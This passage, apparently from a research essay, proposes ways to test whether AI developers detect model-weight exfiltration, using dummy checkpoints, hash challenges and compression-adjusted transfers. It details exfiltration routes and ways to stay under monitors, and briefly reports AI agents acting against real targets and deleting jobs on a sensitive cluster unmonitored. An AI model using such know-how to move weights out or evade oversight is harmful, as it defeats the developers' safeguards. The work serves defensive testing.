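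Some security standards require exfiltration tests. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that requires organisations to run these tests at intervals they choose. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* lists the same control under FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard levels for cloud services. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 05-138 Issue 4* requires suppliers at the top two of its four levels to test their network boundaries at least once a year, through both authorised and covert channels. Neither the US control nor the UK one specifies how much data testers should try to move.

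Companies also sell software that simulates exfiltration. Picus Security's customers run simulated attacks on their own live networks, and Picus publishes the pooled results every year. According to SecurityBrief US, customers' defences prevented 7% of simulated data exfiltration in 2026. Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* gives 3% for 2025 and 9% for 2024. The trend is unclear because SecurityBrief US writes that the figure "remained" at 7%, which conflicts with the 3%, but all three figures are very low. Picus has a commercial interest in finding weak defences, and its customers are mostly not AI developers. Its scores also measure whether a defence blocked an attempt, but a developer needs to know how much data got out first.

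The closest work in AI is research on detecting weights hidden in a model's replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* has a co-author who works at Anthropic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that their simulated traffic streams, which resample one pool of 250 replies, don't give confidence limits for a new deployment. These were laboratory tests on open-weight models, and they didn't test whether security staff would notice an alert and act on it.

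Anthropic's own documents don't make clear whether it has tested its egress limits. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company lists these limits among ten controls and redacts its caveats on six of them without identifying which.

### Five designs

A developer has at least five ways to test the last step, or to design a test that avoids it, without letting usable weights out. Few come from published proposals about weights, so the table gives the origin of each.

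| Design | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size dummy checkpoint | The transfer at full volume and the defenders' response | Staff time, and days or weeks of waiting | It has to resemble the real file closely | CISA's mock data, scaled up by inference |
| Open-weight or retired model | The same, plus compression and running the copy | The same, plus AI chips to load it | Defenders may guard it less carefully | Detector research uses open models; a live test is an inference |
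| Real weights under a destroyed key | Reading the real file and moving it | Careful cryptographic engineering | One mistake could release the weights | Inference from a common way of deleting data |
| Proof of reading | A bulk read of the real file | A few days' work | It doesn't test the transfer | Similar checks exist for cloud storage; use on weights is an inference |
| Separate entry and exit tests | Each half of a theft | Two exercises | The results may not combine | CISA and DOT&E |

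Sending a 1 TB dummy file out of a cloud costs about $90 at 9 cents per gigabyte, which has often been around the list price for outbound data. Nearly all of the test's expense is the time people spend planting the file, running the transfer and investigating the result.

With an open-weight model, testers can also try thefts that random numbers can't represent, such as reading the weights out of accelerator memory or hiding them in the model's replies, and they can check that a compressed copy still works. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, is about the right size. However, testers could download the model from the internet and claim to have stolen it. The control team can prevent this by slightly changing a random selection of weights and checking for those changes in the copy that arrives. The forensic watermark in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, which stores 128 bits in a single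 layer, could serve the same purpose if it survived the thief's compression.

An open-weight model is a better stand-in than a retired closed model, unless the developer's software can't run open-weight models. A retired model would be more realistic, because it uses the developer's own formats and software. But a model that needed strict protection in 2025 doesn't become harmless when the company stops selling it, and its weights may reveal methods the company still uses.

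Encrypting the real weights seems attractive because the test would have to open the real file, which could set off its alarms. A trusted program would read the checkpoint, encrypt each piece with a random key held only in memory, and pass the encrypted pieces to the testers to send out. Once the program erases the key, the pieces are useless. Cloud companies delete customers' data in much the same way. But if a bug writes the key to a log, or a crash saves the program's memory to disk, someone may be able to recover a frontier model, and the developer can't retrieve it.

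In a safer and nearly equivalent test, the trusted program reads the real file, discards the data, and gives the testers the same amount of random data. Properly encrypted weights look like random data to anyone without the key, so the defenders face the same reads and the same outgoing traffic. This only loses proof that the outgoing bytes came from the real file, and a hash challenge can still prove that somebody read it. There seems to be little reason to use the encrypted version.

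The control team can extend the single-block hash challenge described earlier to the whole file. It sends the testers a new random number, and they compute one hash of that number followed by the entire checkpoint. Only the 32-byte hash leaves the network, but the testers have to read the whole checkpoint to compute it. At 1 GB per second, reading the 2.1 TB example takes 35 minutes, long enough for a monitor to notice an unusual bulk read. Cryptographers devised related checks to let customers verify that a storage company still held their files.

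### A worked test with 1 TB of dummy data

The test below is a proposal that combines CISA's mock data, DOT&E's timing measurements and the egress limits Anthropic describes. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. The control team generates 1 TB of random data, the size of an 8-bit copy of a model with a trillion parameters. It divides the file into a million blocks of 1 megabyte and records the hash of each block, a list of 32 megabytes. A program can generate all of this data from a short secret seed, which saves storing a second copy. The seed has to stay away from the testers, because they could send it out instead of the file.
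2. Someone on the control team puts the file beside the production checkpoint, with the same format, access rules, encryption and logging. A scheduled program loads it about as often as the inference servers load the real one. Otherwise every read of the dummy would look suspicious.
3. The developer caps outgoing traffic from the storage cluster at 100 GB a day, about 9.3 Mbit/s, counting all exits together. Sending the whole file at this speed takes ten days.
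4. The testers start with an account that can read the file, because the test is about what happens after a thief gets that far. They send the data to a server outside the network that the control team runs. The defenders know nothing about the test.
5. The outside server compares each block with the list of hashes, records when it arrived, and deletes it.
6. The test ends when the defenders cut the connection, when the whole file has arrived, or when the control team stops it for safety.

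The testers should use a fixed script for the transfer rather than an AI agent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times in July 2026 with internet access, and that in ten runs AI models acted against real targets. A script that can contact only one address doesn't have this problem.

The control team measures how much data left before the defenders noticed, how long they took to cut the connection, and what share of the file the outside server received. These numbers depend on one another:

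data lost = transfer rate × (time to detection + time from detection to cut-off)

Suppose the testers use the whole cap. An analyst decides after 30 hours that the traffic is suspicious, and the connection is cut six hours later. The testers will have copied out 125 GB by the time the analyst decides and 150 GB, or 15% of the file, by the cut-off.

The control team should define detection as the moment a person judges the transfer to be suspicious, and record the first automatic alert separately. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Picus's customers logged 58% of simulated attacker activity but raised alerts on only 14% of it. If the defenders miss the dummy, the control team can check whether the transfer was missing from the logs, was logged but matched no rule, or triggered an alert that nobody read, since each failure needs a different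 fix.

How staff detect the transfer also matters. If they notice it because the dummy file fills a disk or slows a training run, the monitoring has still failed, and a more careful thief might get away with the file. The same post on Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover the agent, and the company found out because the jobs had disappeared.

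One transfer at the full cap is weak evidence of whether a slower theft would be detected. Transfers at several speeds would also test Brown and colleagues' assumption that the daily chance of detection is 0.1% however fast the thief works.

Suppose the defenders catch thieves after ten days on average, whatever the transfer speed. A thief who sends 10 GB a day would get about 100 GB before losing the connection, and one who sends 100 GB a day would get about 1 TB, the whole file. If instead an alarm goes off whenever 100 GB has gone to an unfamiliar server, both thieves would get about 100 GB. A few test transfers at each speed would show whether detection depends more on time or on volume, and so whether a speed cap or a volume alarm would help more.

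The 0.1% figure is much easier to refute than to confirm. If it were right, the defenders would catch a ten-day transfer only about one time in 100, so catching one is strong evidence that their daily chance of detection is higher. But if they miss a ten-day transfer, their daily chance could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it is 0.1% or lower, testers would have to send data undetected for about eight years.

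After the first test, the security staff know that dummy checkpoints exist, and they may write a rule to detect them. The control team can make this harder by generating new data under a new name for each test. Afterwards, as with a flag, it can read the dummy and the real checkpoint from the same account to see whether the rule that caught the dummy also fires for the real file. If it doesn't, the result applies only to the dummy. Repeated tests may also lead staff to assume that every large transfer is a test, so they should get credit for cutting off a transfer without first asking whether it is real.

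A test can disturb live services, and the defenders' response is a greater danger than the test's traffic. An extra 9 Mbit/s is very little for a data centre, though a test at 10 Gbit/s might slow other work. In CISA's exercise, staff isolated a machine and sent it for forensic examination. If defenders did this to a storage server that the inference service depends on, customers could lose access to the model.

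DOT&E's rules let testers use a white card, which is a simulated event, when a system is too fragile to attack for real. An AI developer could use white cards for the response too. When staff order a server shut down, the control team would note the time and tell them to proceed as if it had happened. But a simulated shutdown doesn't show that a real one would work, and OpenAI's automatic stop failed when the company needed it in September 2026. Staff should therefore actually block the route the testers are using, and simulate only the actions that would affect systems customers rely on.

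The worked test covers one route. The British standard refers to "authorised and covert channels", so it makes sense to test others too, such as copying the dummy to another customer's account at the same cloud company or trying to carry it out of the building on a portable drive. Testing the route through a model's replies needs a different set-up, with an open-weight model on a server the testers control and ordinary customer traffic for comparison.

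### Shrinking the dummy for a thief who compresses

Random data can't be compressed, so a 1 TB dummy represents a thief who sends the file as it is. To represent a thief who compresses the file first, the control team can shrink the dummy in proportion to the bits per parameter left after compression. The table applies this to the trillion-parameter model and the cap of 100 GB a day.

| Bits per parameter after compression | Size of dummy | Time to send | Evidence that the model would still work |
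|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no compression) | 1,000 GB | 10 days | Developers release models at this precision |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5 days | Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use about this for most weights |
| 3.01 | 376 GB | 3.8 days | A 7-billion-parameter model lost 5 points on MMLU |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 35 hours | A 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points on MMLU |
| 0.5 | 63 GB | 15 hours | An assumption in the theft model; no score at this level |

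In the worked example, the defenders cut the connection after 36 hours and 150 GB. That is a good result if the thief was sending the 8-bit file, because 85% of it had not been sent. A thief who had compressed the weights to 1.15 bits would have finished about an hour and a half before the connection was cut. It is unknown whether a frontier model would still work after that much compression, so the developer should report the number of bytes lost instead of "passed" or "failed".

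A single 1 TB transfer can cover every row if the outside server records when each block arrives, because those times show when each smaller amount had left. This works as long as the thief would send the compressed file at the same speed.

A smaller dummy leaves out part of the theft, because a thief has to read the whole file to compress it. Testers can imitate this by reading all of the 1 TB dummy and sending out only 144 GB. Defenders might also notice the computing needed for compression, though Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief could work on the weights in pieces to keep the load down. Testers could include this step by running the compression software on an open-weight model inside the network while the defenders watch for unusual activity.

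Random data is a fair stand-in for stolen weights crossing the network boundary, because a competent thief would encrypt the compressed weights before sending them, and encrypted data looks random. It is a weaker stand-in inside the network, where a monitor that inspects files as programs read them might distinguish it from real weights, which follow statistical patterns that random bytes lack. An open-weight model is a more reliable stand-in for testing such a monitor.

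### Combining separate tests of entry and exit

The example test gives the testers an account that can read the weights, so it doesn't measure how hard that account is to get. A separate red-team exercise can measure that. The developer can then multiply the chance of getting the account by the chance of getting the weights out with it to estimate the overall chance of theft.

In an ordinary exercise, a team that fails to break in never tests whether it could get data out. With this approach, CISA's team could still send out its gigabyte. DOT&E also allowed a white card when a break-in failed, so that testers could find out how defenders would have responded if it had succeeded.

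The multiplication is valid only if the exit figure is the chance of getting out for attackers who have already got in, and a separate exit test may measure something else. Suppose half of a developer's attackers are skilled and half aren't:

| | Get in | Get out, if in | Complete the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Unskilled attackers | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 30% | 45% | 20.5% |

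If the developer tests entry and exit separately, each with a representative mix of testers, it measures success rates of 30% and 45%. Multiplying them gives 13.5%, but the true chance of theft is 20.5%. The product is too low because most attackers who get in are skilled and also better at getting out, so their chance of getting out is 68%.

An exit test can also make theft look easier than it is. An intruder who makes a lot of noise getting in may put the defenders on alert, which makes the transfer harder. A test that starts quietly, from an account the control team handed over, leaves out that difficulty.

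A developer can reduce both errors by starting the exit test where the entry test ended, with the same team, the same compromised machines and whatever suspicion the team has already caused. CISA did roughly this when its team launched some of the conspicuous actions from machines and accounts it had already taken over. If the team didn't get in, the control team should choose a starting point that a skilled attacker could plausibly reach. The developer should also use testers of similar skill for both halves and calculate a separate result for each class of attacker, as in the table. If it has only the two averages and knows nothing about how they are related, it can conclude only that the chance of theft is between zero and 30%.
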